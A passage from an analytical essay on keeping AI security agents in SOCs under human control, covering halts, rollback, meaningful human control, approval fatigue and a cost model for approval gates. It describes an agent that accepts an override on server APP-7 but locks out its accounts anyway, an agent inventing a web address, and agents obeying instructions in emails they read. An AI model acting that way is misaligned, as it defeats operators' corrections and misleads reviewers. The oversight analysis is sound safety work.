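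This kind of halt may leave the underlying process running without the model, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out. In a SOC, that process could include a queue of isolation commands that the agent has already sent, so the SOC would also have to cancel the queue and the agent's logins. CIOL adds that OpenAI hasn't published how often it has used Control Room to end jobs or how many of those stops followed false alarms.

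### Corrections that change nothing

Instead of stopping an agent, a supervisor may tell it to do something differently. An agent that plans its own steps can accept this instruction, work it into its plan and carry on much as before. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) calls this correction absorption.

Suppose a supervisor tells a SOC agent to keep server APP-7 connected. The agent agrees, then blocks every account that uses APP-7, so customers lose the service anyway. The agent still has evidence of ransomware on the server and the goal of containing it, so it looks for another permitted way to do so, without necessarily defying the supervisor. The log would show that the agent accepted the override within seconds.

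Sahoo proposes comparing how much an agent's behaviour changed after a correction with how much the operator meant it to change. The supervisor here wanted customers to keep the service, so the SOC should check whether they can still use it. The comparison is harder when the correction is vague, such as "be more careful with servers". Sahoo uses an invented scenario, so it isn't clear how often deployed agents absorb corrections. A SOC can avoid much of the problem by enforcing important corrections through permissions. If the agent loses the power to act on APP-7 and its accounts, it can't get around the order by changing its plan.

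### Rollback

Rolling back an action, which restores the previous state, takes as much preparation as halting one. Kang and colleagues require a rehearsed rollback for each reversible action and a documented fallback that keeps the risk as low as possible for each high-impact action. The instructions list the preconditions, the dependencies between systems, the privileges the operator needs, the order of recovery, and how to verify the result. For APP-7, the operator might have to unfreeze the service account before reconnecting the server, because the application won't start without its login.

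They also measure the time from the start of the rollback until the system is back in a safe state, and compare it with a fixed limit. Exceeding the limit or failing a rehearsal suspends the agent's authority until a new test succeeds, which gives the SOC a practical reason to keep its rollbacks working.

Recovery time can greatly understate the length of an outage. In the migration case, the server's owner confirmed the migration at 02:17 and the server was back at 02:21, so recovery took about four minutes, but customers were without the service for more than 17 minutes. The supervisor took more than five minutes to open the alert, and the owner did not confirm the migration for another eight. Reaching the owner faster would have helped more than a faster rollback.

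Restoring the old state can also destroy legitimate work done since, as happened when Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy in their file experiment. They tried two safer methods. The first restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit, which protected later work but left the agent's edit in place. The second merged the versions, which worked when the two edits were in separate paragraphs and left overlapping edits for a person to resolve. In a database test, deleting a table the agent had created made the database look exactly as it had before, but also deleted a row someone else had since added. For a firewall, the equivalent precaution is to check for later changes before restoring yesterday's rules, and to consult an engineer if any are found.

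Some effects can't be undone, and the best available remedy is compensation, such as a message correcting an earlier false one. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes an undo screen that shows which steps will be reversed and which won't. That would help after a mass lockout, where undoing it would restore the logins but not the orders customers had abandoned. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing an undo by its consequences, since cancelling an agent's command doesn't remove data that someone has already copied.

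Recovery can cause damage when the agent doesn't know whether its first attempt worked. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that retrying blindly can duplicate the effect, and recommends checking with the outside service first. Suppose an agent resets a password and the confirmation gets lost. The user sets a new password, and the agent's second reset locks the user out again. An intruder who can interrupt network traffic could deliberately block such confirmations.

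Rollback seems to have received little research attention. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a memory over long periods, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in 27 of 435 works (about 6%). Fewer still had a way to undo effects outside the agent, such as a payment or a deletion. The survey doesn't cover security products, which often have a button for reconnecting an isolated computer. But SOCs that build their own agents on general-purpose tools probably won't get a tested rollback with those tools.

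### What a safe state is for a defence

The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to bring a high-risk system "to a halt in a safe state". Perez (2026) observes in *The Law of Stop* that such rules rarely specify what counts as safe. Pressing an escalator's stop button is generally safe, although a sudden stop can injure riders. A chemical plant needs to shut down in sequence. An automated security agent responding to an attack is more like the plant, because stopping it abruptly may release whatever it was containing.

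Suppose an agent has isolated 15 computers, 12 infected and 3 healthy, and 5 more infected computers are still connected. If the supervisor halts the agent because of the three mistakes, the five can keep infecting others until an analyst reaches them. It would be better to reconnect the three and narrow the agent's authority while still letting it isolate the five. But if the agent is isolating healthy computers faster than anyone can check them, halting it may do less harm.

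In a safe state, the agent should therefore start no new containment, while the sensors and alerts keep running so that people can see the attack. Fixed rules that people approved separately, such as antivirus quarantine, can also continue. For factories, Ghanem suggests either keeping the current defences unchanged or increasing passive monitoring. In the mass-lockout case, Kang and colleagues would stop the agent from acting automatically and use milder measures instead, such as slowing login attempts, asking for extra proof of identity, or blocking only the sources of the failed logins.

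Deciding what should happen to containment already in place is harder. Many sections of a network might be under thirty-minute isolations that the agent would normally renew. If the agent halts and the time limits run out, infected computers reconnect automatically. If the halt freezes the time limits, a wrongly isolated medication server stays offline until someone remembers to reconnect it. Neither default suits every asset, so the SOC could let isolation expire on servers that a hospital ward needs and keep it in place on office laptops. When the agent halts, the supervisor would immediately get a list of everything still isolated.

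Control Room "fails closed", meaning that models get no permission to produce output while the halt service is down. This suits a research laboratory, where a pause mostly delays work. In a SOC, it would let an intruder switch off the defence by attacking the halt service. If the agent instead kept running, the same attack would leave a defence that nobody could stop. A compromise is to allow the agent only a few short, low-impact actions, such as slowing one computer's connections, while it can't reach the halt service.

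### Who may give the order, and whether it is genuine

The power to override should depend on who knows the relevant facts. The owner of APP-7 knew about the migration and the SOC supervisor did not, so the owner should at least be able to contest the isolation quickly. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends giving each action an identifier that an affected person can quote without access to the agent's console. Whoever receives the complaint still has to decide whether to lift the isolation, because an owner may not know that the server is infected. Halting the whole agent affects everyone it protects, so that power belongs with the shift supervisor or someone at a similar level.

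An intruder with the supervisor's stolen login can also issue a halt order. An email that the agent reads during an investigation can have the same effect if the agent treats instructions in its evidence as commands, so the halt channel should be separate from everything the agent reads. To detect a false order, the SOC can check whether the supposed sender is on shift, whether the order came from a familiar device, and whether halting would help an attack in progress. It can also notify the rest of the shift at once and call the supposed sender on a number that an intruder couldn't have changed.

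Verifying an override order takes time, and a genuine order to halt may be urgent. Requiring two people for every override would make a timely halt less likely. If each person independently has a 0.85 chance of responding competently in time, the chance that both do is about 0.72. A security operations center can avoid most of the conflict between speed and verification by obeying the less dangerous part of an order immediately. One person could order the agent to stop starting new containment, while reconnecting isolated computers would need a second person. No override should be able to turn off logging, since an intruder would want that most.

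Under this arrangement, an intruder with one stolen login still gets a few minutes without automatic containment. If ransomware can spread through the network in that time, the SOC may prefer to require confirmation even for the first step, and accept that the agent will sometimes continue a mistake while the supervisor finds a colleague to confirm.

### Justifying an override

An override is also a security decision, and a person can make it on bad grounds. Suppose an agent isolates a finance director's laptop, the director complains, and an analyst reconnects it without looking at the evidence. That override is unjustified even if the laptop turns out to be clean. It would have been justified if the analyst had first checked two independent sensors and found nothing, even if an intruder had hidden from both.

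A supervisor who stops an agent should have to justify that decision to the same standard as the agent's own actions, but the timing can differ. A supervisor watching an agent isolate a computer every three seconds should stop it first. A one-line reason in the record, such as "healthy machines going offline", is enough at that moment, with a full account after the incident. The record should also preserve what the supervisor's screen showed, or reviewers will judge the decision using information that arrived later.

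If only those who override have to explain themselves, staff will learn that it is safer to let the agent continue. Perez gives the example of a man who became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February 2026. Riders passed for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which anyone had the authority to use, and the man died ten days later. Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 that remained in the analysis, nobody stopped the system. For agentic systems, people mostly lacked the technical ability to do so. Collections of harmful incidents leave out many cases where a stop prevented the harm, so the true share of failures to stop is probably lower.

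A SOC should therefore ask staff to record their reasons for keeping an automated action as well as for reversing one, at least when the action is high-impact. If the agent freezes a critical server's account, a supervisor who leaves the freeze in place should record why, just as a colleague who lifts it would. The requirement doesn't have to cover every alert, because staff would soon paste in the same sentence each time.

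## Whether human control is real or nominal

An analyst can have a working veto, a halt button and a rehearsed rollback, and still approve whatever the agent proposes. The decision records will then show the analyst's approval of every action, even if the analyst read none of the requests. A forum needs a way to distinguish such approval from a decision. The fullest attempt to make this distinction began in the debate on autonomous weapons.

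### From weapons to a general theory

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British non-profit that campaigns against harmful weapons, as Moyes recalls in *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016). Article 36's memo to diplomats, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), warns that a person in or on the loop may control nothing, for example if they press a "fire button" every time a light comes on and have no other information. Roff and Moyes's *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) starts from the premise that pressing the button on a computer's cue, without understanding the situation, doesn't count as control.

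The memo also describes a weapon that nobody directs at the last moment. A commander chooses an area and launches a munition, which attacks the first object there whose features, such as engine heat, match its programmed target. A tractor or a school bus might match too. But if the area is small and fixed and the time is short, Article 36 would expect the commander to know what else is there and to weigh the risk. So approving each target is neither necessary nor sufficient for control.

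Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, offer a theory that covers both people. They build on the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who hold that people are morally responsible for an action when it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this process to include machines and the people around them, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

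The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. Its answer must be right, and it must also change when the facts do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It did well on its photographs, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

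By this standard, an agent that isolates any server on which thousands of files are renamed is not under human control, even when it stops real ransomware. It would also isolate a server during a migration that renamed that many files, so it isn't responding to its owners' reason for isolating servers, which is to stop someone from destroying their data.

The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may fairly hold them responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody meets the condition, because each group has only one of the two kinds of understanding.

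### The analyst who clicks and the manager who signed

Suppose the SOC in the migration case had required human approval before its agent acted. At 02:03 an analyst's screen shows mass renaming on APP-7, a ransomware confidence score of 0.93 and an "approve" button. The analyst clicks the button four seconds later.

The screen doesn't show that the change calendar is 31 hours old, so the analyst would have clicked the same way whether or not a migration was under way. The click therefore doesn't help the system track the facts. As for tracing, the analyst probably expects blame if the server turns out to be healthy, but doesn't know that the agent lacks current information about planned changes. Roughly like the person with the fire button, the analyst has the responsibility without the understanding.

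The manager who wrote the agent's scope in March is asleep at 02:03. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the manager could still have control, because a person can control an outcome from far away and long before it happens. They also accept that a system can track the reasons of someone other than its operator. If the manager's rules stop the agent from isolating a server when the calendar is stale, the agent is responding to the manager's wish to avoid interrupting planned work. The manager may therefore have more control over the isolation than the analyst who approved it.

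The manager's control can lapse without anyone noticing. If the vendor replaced the model in August, the manager may no longer know what the agent will do. The approval gate can also weaken the manager's control. A manager who believes an analyst checks every isolation may stop feeling responsible for the rules, while the analyst assumes the rules have already excluded anything dangerous. The manager, who was the only person meeting the tracing condition, then no longer meets it.

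The tracking and tracing conditions do not guarantee good decisions. If a manager knowingly lets the agent cut off paying customers at the slightest alarm, the system tracks the manager's reasons, and the outages can be traced to someone who understood what the agent would do. The manager has behaved badly but is still in control, so an accountability forum knows whom to question.

### Whether the idea is too vague to test

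The standard objection to "meaningful human control" is that "meaningful" has no clear definition. An article in Just Security warned that without one the term risked being only "a pleasant-sounding catchphrase". According to the report of a 2014 meeting at the International Committee of the Red Cross, participants recognized that human control mattered but were less clear about what would make it meaningful. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), lists several things people might be supposed to control, including the weapon, its critical functions and each individual attack. Similarly, a security operations center (SOC) must choose whether people control the AI agent, its power to isolate servers or each isolation.

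The two conditions narrow the idea but leave gaps. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) points out that the theory doesn't settle whether understanding a system means knowing how it usually behaves or requires expert knowledge of its inner workings. The theory is deliberately vague here so that it can fit different settings. Kozlovski's main objection is that the relevant reasons may not favour a single action. Reasonable people could disagree about how to weigh the ransomware on the hospital's medication server against the ward's needs. If so, an agent that isolates the server and one that leaves it connected might both be responding to the right reasons, and the tracking condition can't determine which of them is under control.

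The objection is weaker for a particular SOC than for a treaty. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* treats tracking as a matter of degree, which suggests it can be measured. Tracking requires answers to change with the facts, and the SOC can test this by replaying the APP-7 case 50 times with a migration on the calendar and 50 times without one. If the agent isolates the server in 47 runs of each set, it isn't tracking planned changes. The SOC can test its analysts the same way by showing the request to two groups and listing the migration for only one.

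Tracing is harder to test, but the SOC can examine the manager on past cases. It might pick 20 in which the agent either isolated a computer or left it alone, and ask the manager what the agent did in each. A manager who gets 11 right is doing little better than chance. To test the second part of the condition, the SOC can ask the manager and the analyst who would have to explain it if the agent took down the payroll server tonight. Different answers would be a bad sign.

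These tests can't supply a pass mark. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say the threshold depends on the purpose, and their theory doesn't give a number, so two SOCs could claim meaningful control on very different scores. A forum can at least compare the scores, which it couldn't do if each SOC reported only that a human approved the action.

### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Some of the doubt about approval gates predates AI agents. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation: the more a system does by itself, the more its operators lose the skills and awareness they need when it fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this to agents and conclude that overseeing them weakens people's ability to oversee.

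Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which students did a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that usually flagged important events, and others had only the gauges. When the aid missed an event that the gauges showed, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, against 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. The gauges gave these students correct information, which a SOC analyst facing an intruder may not have.

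Approval fatigue is the decline in a person's scrutiny as they handle more requests. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents make it worse because users must approve a stream of steps while also following a plan, judging each action as an expert would and doing their own work. They also mention anchoring, in which people agree more readily with a machine if they see its answer before forming their own. Their position paper draws heavily on older research into other kinds of automation, so it gives good reason to expect these problems in a SOC but doesn't measure them there.

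More direct evidence comes from people who use coding agents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports in which agents damaged or leaked files, or had weaknesses that could lead to this. The user's review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt told the user too little. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain anything. Reports of harm can't show how often careful approval prevents it, so these numbers describe how review fails, not how often.

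### What analysts did with an AI's reports

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports a field study in a large university's security operations center (SOC). Two doctoral students worked there as analysts for about 14 months and built an AI agent to help with tickets, the SOC's files on individual alerts. The agent looked up evidence, drafted a report, gave a verdict and recommended what to do. It could only read data, so it could not isolate anything. The study compared the agent's drafts with the final reports on 108 tickets from six analysts.

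| Part of the AI's draft | Tickets on which analysts kept it | Share of 108 |
|---|---|---|
| Text, in whole or in part | 98 | 91% |
| Recommendation | 74 | 69% |
| Verdict (benign, uncertain or malicious) | 72 | 67% |

The 91% looks like rubber-stamping. Analysts reused 35 drafts word for word, and on 91 tickets they didn't message the agent after the opening request. One analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

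But the analysts often kept the evidence and rejected the conclusion. The 69% for recommendations overstates their agreement because it includes 38 tickets on which the agent had found nothing wrong and recommended no action, which left nothing to reject. Analysts struck out the recommended action on 34 of the other 70 tickets, or about half. They also knew things that the agent didn't. Of the 26 alerts that the agent called uncertain and analysts closed as benign, 15 came from the same kind of network tunnel, which students at a university often set up. One analyst asked where a suspicious web address had come from and discovered that the agent had invented it.

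On this reading, the analysts were in control and the agent only saved them typing. Banstola and colleagues lean toward this view and say their observations seem to ease the worry about overtrust.

The same data could also come from tired analysts who wanted to close tickets. The analysts' changes mostly made the cases less serious. They removed 34 recommended actions and added none, raised the agent's verdict on only two tickets, and deleted its stated uncertainty on 26. Experienced analysts who recognised harmless traffic might have made the same changes. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that nobody independently established which verdicts were right. The data include the invented address that an analyst caught, but would not include any that analysts missed.

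Several features of the study would also have made its analysts more careful than most. Their managers had picked them for their experience, they chose which tickets to give the agent, and they used the tool at their own risk because management had not officially approved it. Three of them handled 100 of the 108 tickets. To tell the two readings apart, someone would have to give the same tickets to analysts who can't see the AI's draft, or add known errors to the drafts and count how many remain after review.

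The study offers stronger evidence about what analysts need to check a machine. At first the agent reported its lookups as text, and analysts used it on only three tickets in more than four weeks. The researchers then made the software attach a screenshot of each page the agent had consulted. The language model produced only text, so it couldn't have faked the images. Analysts used the agent on 105 tickets after that, and kept at least some of its screenshots on 90% of them. A screenshot proves that the page contained the information, but not that the agent looked in the right place or that an attacker hadn't shaped what the page showed.

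### How many requests a reviewer can handle

If reviewers tire, asking them to approve every action may be less safe than asking them to approve only some. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) tried to work out when this happens. Turan wrote 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many deliberately ambiguous or disguised, and labelled each as safe, needing approval or forbidden. A language model scored the risk of the less clear-cut actions, and fixed rules scored the rest. The system then let low-risk actions through and escalated the others to a reviewer.

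Turan first tested whether reviewers would agree on what is risky by having a language model play three of them, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one called 45 safe. This shows how much judgments of safety can depend on attitude to risk, but Turan chose the attitudes, and human analysts might agree more or less.

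The tired reviewer is also a simulation. Turan assumes a capacity C, the number of requests a reviewer can handle before tiring. The chance of a correct review after ℓ requests is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests. After that, the chance of a correct review falls by two percentage points with each request, until it reaches 20% at the 65th. Over all 125 requests, the reviewer is right a little under half the time. The table shows how many dangerous actions get through, as a share of all actions that should have been stopped for approval or blocked.

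| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, escalating everything let through 57% of the danger, compared with 42% at the best intermediate escalation rate. If the reviewer never tired, escalating almost everything would have the lowest total penalty, because Turan penalizes letting a forbidden action through 50 times as heavily as a false alarm.

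The shape of this result follows from the assumption about reviewer fatigue. Turan acknowledges that no reviewer's fatigue was measured. If the capacity were 125 or more, the simulated reviewer would catch everything and escalating every action would be best. So the simulation shows that a SOC can have too much human review, but whether a particular SOC does depends on a capacity figure that only its own analysts can provide. The simulated reviewer also makes no mistakes when fresh, unlike real reviewers. At a capacity of 25, even the best policy lets through two in five dangerous actions, partly because the test cases are hard.

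Turan says the next step is a study with real reviewers. Real users' behavior is more complicated than the model suggests. Anthropic reported in 2026 that experienced users of its agents let more actions through automatically but also interrupted the agents more often. This could reflect fatigue, or people learning where to look. In a SOC, an opponent can also use a high volume of requests to wear reviewers down.

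### A court asks whether the humans mattered

Uber deactivated the accounts of several drivers after its software detected signs of fraud. European data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, but Uber argued that its own staff had reviewed the cases. A lower court accepted this argument in 2021. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it, finding that the human involvement was not much more than a symbolic act. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had.

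The court ruled on the ride-hailing company Ola the same day. Ola's software built profiles of its drivers, including a score for the probability of fraud, and the judges required the company to give drivers more information about these profiles.

In the Uber ruling, the company had to prove that its reviewers made a difference, and a log of approvals would not have been enough. A security operations centre (SOC) in the same position would want records of its analysts' training, what each of them saw, how long they looked and how often they disagreed with the agent. The rate of disagreement is easy to misread, because analysts who never reject a request may not be paying attention, or the agent may have made no mistakes in that period.

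The same question arises, with far more at stake, in a dispute over AI targeting. Kozlovski lists Maven, Palantir's military system, among the tools that recommend targets to people. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told The Next Web in June that a human makes the final decision, and said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the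 Minab strike.

The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. The pace of the strikes doesn't show whether human control was real, because the time available for each target depended on the number of reviewers. One reviewer working without a break would have had under a minute and a half for each of 1,000 targets, while 50 working in parallel would have had more than an hour. An investigator would need to know how many people examined the school, what they saw, and whether any of them could have found out that the intelligence was old.

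### Remedies and the evidence for them

The obvious remedy is to ask people less often and tell them more each time. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system for coding agents that takes this approach. It holds an agent's changes in a separate area and interrupts the user only when the agent tries to reach something sensitive, such as a secret key. When the agent finishes, the user sees which files would change and accepts or rejects the result. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as with the usual prompts (99%) and needed fewer interactions with the user. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage in 8, and the other changes were still waiting for the user's decision.

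Fewer requests don't guarantee more careful reading, because people can approve one long list without reading it as easily as many short ones. A SOC also can't hold a server isolation in a separate area, because the server goes offline as soon as it is isolated. It can still show analysts the effects of an action instead of the command. An analyst learns more from "disconnect 212 users; calendar last updated 31 hours ago" than from "Isolate APP-7".

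The SOC can test whether analysts read the requests they approve by planting some that a careful analyst should refuse, such as isolating a server during a listed migration, and making sure that approving one has no effect. As with drills, a few cases give only a rough success rate, so learning much about one analyst takes months. Planting cases may also improve the reviewing. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people searching cluttered images missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Bad requests from a good agent are rare, so an analyst's work resembles the 1% case. For the same reason, a week full of planted cases will make analysts look better than they are on an ordinary night.

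Separating roles addresses anchoring, because the analyst who worked through a case with the agent has already absorbed its account. A colleague could instead review the evidence, record a view, and only then see the agent's verdict and decide whether to approve the containment. Mitchell and colleagues recommend related measures, including deliberate points of friction, rotation to protect attention, and training in recognising fatigue. They derive these from research on automation and human-computer interaction, so a SOC that adopts them should measure whether its analysts then catch more planted cases. It should also expect the second analyst to rely on the first, which removes the benefit of a second person if each assumes the other has checked.

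Analysts can also review plans instead of steps. Instead of making 30 separate requests, the agent asks once for permission to isolate up to 30 office laptops, for at most half an hour each, wherever two named sensors agree. The analyst has time to think about this request, takes on something like the manager's role, and has a chance of meeting both conditions for control.

Agents sometimes depart from their plans, but Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. The SOC should therefore turn the approved plan into temporary permissions that the agent can't exceed. If the plan is to isolate 30 laptops, the agent would have to ask again before isolating another laptop or any server, and it should explain what has changed since the analyst approved the plan.

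## Accountability against speed of response

Even a careful reviewer with all the evidence on one screen takes time to decide, and an intruder can use that time. Some security vendors and commentators therefore want to remove the approval gate, the point at which a system waits for a person's consent. Computer Weekly's *Assume autonomy* makes a version of this case, subject to conditions such as tight limits and easy reversal. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

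1. Attacks move faster than people can review them.
2. Waiting for a review costs more than a mistaken action.
3. The software's decisions are good enough to act on.
4. The organisation can secure accountability before and after the act, so nobody has to consent at the moment of acting.

All four conditions must hold for the same action. A SOC might show that ransomware spreads in minutes and that its agent is excellent at spotting stolen passwords, but that evidence alone would not justify letting the agent isolate a payment server.

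### How fast attacks move

CrowdStrike (2026) puts the average breakout time of criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. It says intruders were 65% faster than in 2024, and in one case began copying data out within four minutes of getting in. CrowdStrike sells software that responds automatically, so it benefits from alarming figures. The average is probably also too low, because an intrusion that defenders stop before it spreads has no breakout time, and defenders are more likely to stop the slow ones.

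Other companies' figures differ, partly because they time different things. *M-Trends 2026*, the report of Google's incident responders at Mandiant, found that the median time between one criminal group's break-in and its hand-off to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025 (Kutscher, 2026). The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in, so the drop reflects a change in how criminals divide the work more than in how fast they work. Sophos (2026) reports that intruders take 3.4 hours to reach Active Directory, the system that manages logins in many companies.

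Kutscher also reports that the median dwell time, the time an intruder is inside before anyone notices, rose from 11 days to 14. A ten-minute approval gate makes almost no difference to an intrusion that went unnoticed for two weeks, since the intruder has probably already spread, so the SOC needs better detection for those cases.

*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) summarises a November post by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which has no product to sell. The NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. Attackers are using AI frameworks built for testing defences, which work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little to run. But they exploit old weaknesses, and ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks the NCSC has seen. The frameworks are also noisy and so easy to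 detect, though the NCSC warns that later ones may be stealthier.

The NCSC gives no breakout times. In *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026), CrowdStrike analyst Eric Loui describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which an AI agent, given only rudimentary instructions, took 90 minutes to find and exploit a flaw. This is the nearest available figure, but it measures the time to get in, so it isn't directly comparable with the 29-minute breakout time.

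Some attacks are too fast for any reviewer, since nobody can approve anything in 27 seconds. Many others leave time for a quick review but not a slow one. In the migration case, the SOC needed about 13 minutes to find out from the server's owner what was happening, and a good share of real intruders would have moved to other systems by then.

### What a delay costs

A simple model shows when waiting is worth it. Let p be the probability that the alert is a real attack, D the cost of a mistaken isolation, and L(t) the expected loss from letting a real attack run during a review of t minutes. Assume for now that the reviewer is always right. If the agent isolates at once, the expected cost is (1−p) × D, because it pays only when it is wrong. If it waits, the expected cost is p × L(t). Acting at once is cheaper when

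p × L(t) > (1−p) × D,

which rearranges to

p > p* = D / (D + L(t)).

The cost of isolating a truly infected machine doesn't appear, because the SOC pays it either way.

To get L(t), suppose that a breakout costs €2 million and that breakout times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 29 minutes. An attacker who hasn't yet spread is then equally likely to do so in any given minute, however long the attack has been running. The chance of a breakout during the review is 1 − e^(−t/29), so

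L(t) = €2,000,000 × (1 − e^(−t/29)).

The table gives the threshold p* for a laptop whose mistaken isolation costs €40,000 and for a critical server where the same mistake costs €5 million. All euro figures are illustrative.

| Length of review | Chance the attack spreads first | L(t) | p* if a mistake costs €40,000 | p* if a mistake costs €5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3% | €68,000 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
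| 5 minutes | 16% | €317,000 | 0.11 | 0.94 |
| 10 minutes | 29% | €583,000 | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| 60 minutes | 87% | €1,747,000 | 0.02 | 0.74 |

If a review takes ten minutes, the agent should isolate the laptop when the probability of an attack is at least 6%, but isolate the server only when it is at least 90%. The claim that delay does more harm than a mistake is true for the laptop but usually false for the server, even though the attack is the same.

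The length of the review matters about as much as the speed of the attack. Cutting the review from ten minutes to one raises the laptop's threshold from 0.06 to 0.37, so the agent has far less reason to act alone. Sasha Slankamenac of Dariel told IT-Online that an analyst can spend most of an hour gathering information before making a judgement, and that an agent can do much of this work. An agent that only collects evidence may therefore remove most of the delay without the power to isolate anything.

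Slowing the attacker works equally well. If the mean breakout time doubles to 58 minutes, a ten-minute review takes up the same share of it as a five-minute review did before. Some of the NCSC's advice does this. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, the agency recommends limiting the rate of requests and planting honeytokens, which are decoy files or credentials in places no legitimate user would go. Honeytokens use up an attacking agent's time, and their alerts are much more likely than most to be real.

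The exponential assumption probably exaggerates the risk of very short delays. It implies that about one breakout in 65 takes less than 27 seconds, the fastest time CrowdStrike recorded, so if CrowdStrike timed even a few hundred breakouts, it should have seen a faster one.

Assuming a perfect reviewer is a bigger simplification, since real reviewers tire. Suppose the reviewer approves every real request but rejects only a share s of the mistaken ones. Waiting then prevents only that share of the damage, so D in the formula becomes s × D. For the critical server, a reviewer who catches half the mistakes lowers the ten-minute threshold from 0.90 to 0.81. A reviewer who approves everything lowers it to zero, and the SOC would do better without the gate, because every mistaken isolation still goes ahead ten minutes later and the real attacks have had ten minutes to spread.

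D is the hardest input to estimate. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's technology chief for architecture, argued in September that mostly organisational factors hold defenders back, and that they can't use AI as freely as attackers because they risk breaking things. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* describes the NCSC's response, a framework for rating how risky each defensive action is and automating the least risky first. Chismon wants more research on proving that "low risk" actions are low risk. For example, AI might analyse traffic logs to show conclusively that an organisation knows every route by which its clients connect. That research would give a SOC a value of D it could defend to a forum.

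### When the attacker wants the mistake

The model so far assumes that mistakes are accidental. The detector in the earlier discussion of justification raised 1,098 alerts, of which 99, or 9%, were real attacks. With a ten-minute review, the threshold for isolating a laptop is 6%, so the agent should isolate on every alert. Its 999 mistaken isolations cost about €40 million, while waiting would have cost about €58 million.

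An opponent then stages 9,000 false alarms. If the agent keeps isolating laptops without waiting for review, its mistakes cost about €400 million. Waiting costs €58 million if the reviewers keep up, but 10,098 reviews of ten minutes each take nearly 1,700 hours. Even if they can't keep up at all and every real attack spreads, waiting costs €198 million, about half as much as isolating. When a mistaken isolation costs €40,000, the chance that an alert is real must exceed 2% to justify isolating a laptop before review, even if the review never finishes. Here that chance is only 1%.

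An opponent also chooses the target. If one mistaken isolation in 20 hits the critical server instead of a laptop, the average mistake costs €288,000, and the ten-minute threshold rises from 0.06 to 0.33. A SOC that calculates D from last year's accidents will set the threshold far too low when an opponent is causing mistakes on purpose. For any asset that an outsider can get isolated, D should reflect the cost of the most damaging mistake.

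The gate is still not safe, because an opponent can also flood the reviewers and start the real attack while they are busy. But a flood of requests takes up the SOC's time, whereas the same flood would take the company's computers offline if the agent had no gate.

### How often automated response is wrong

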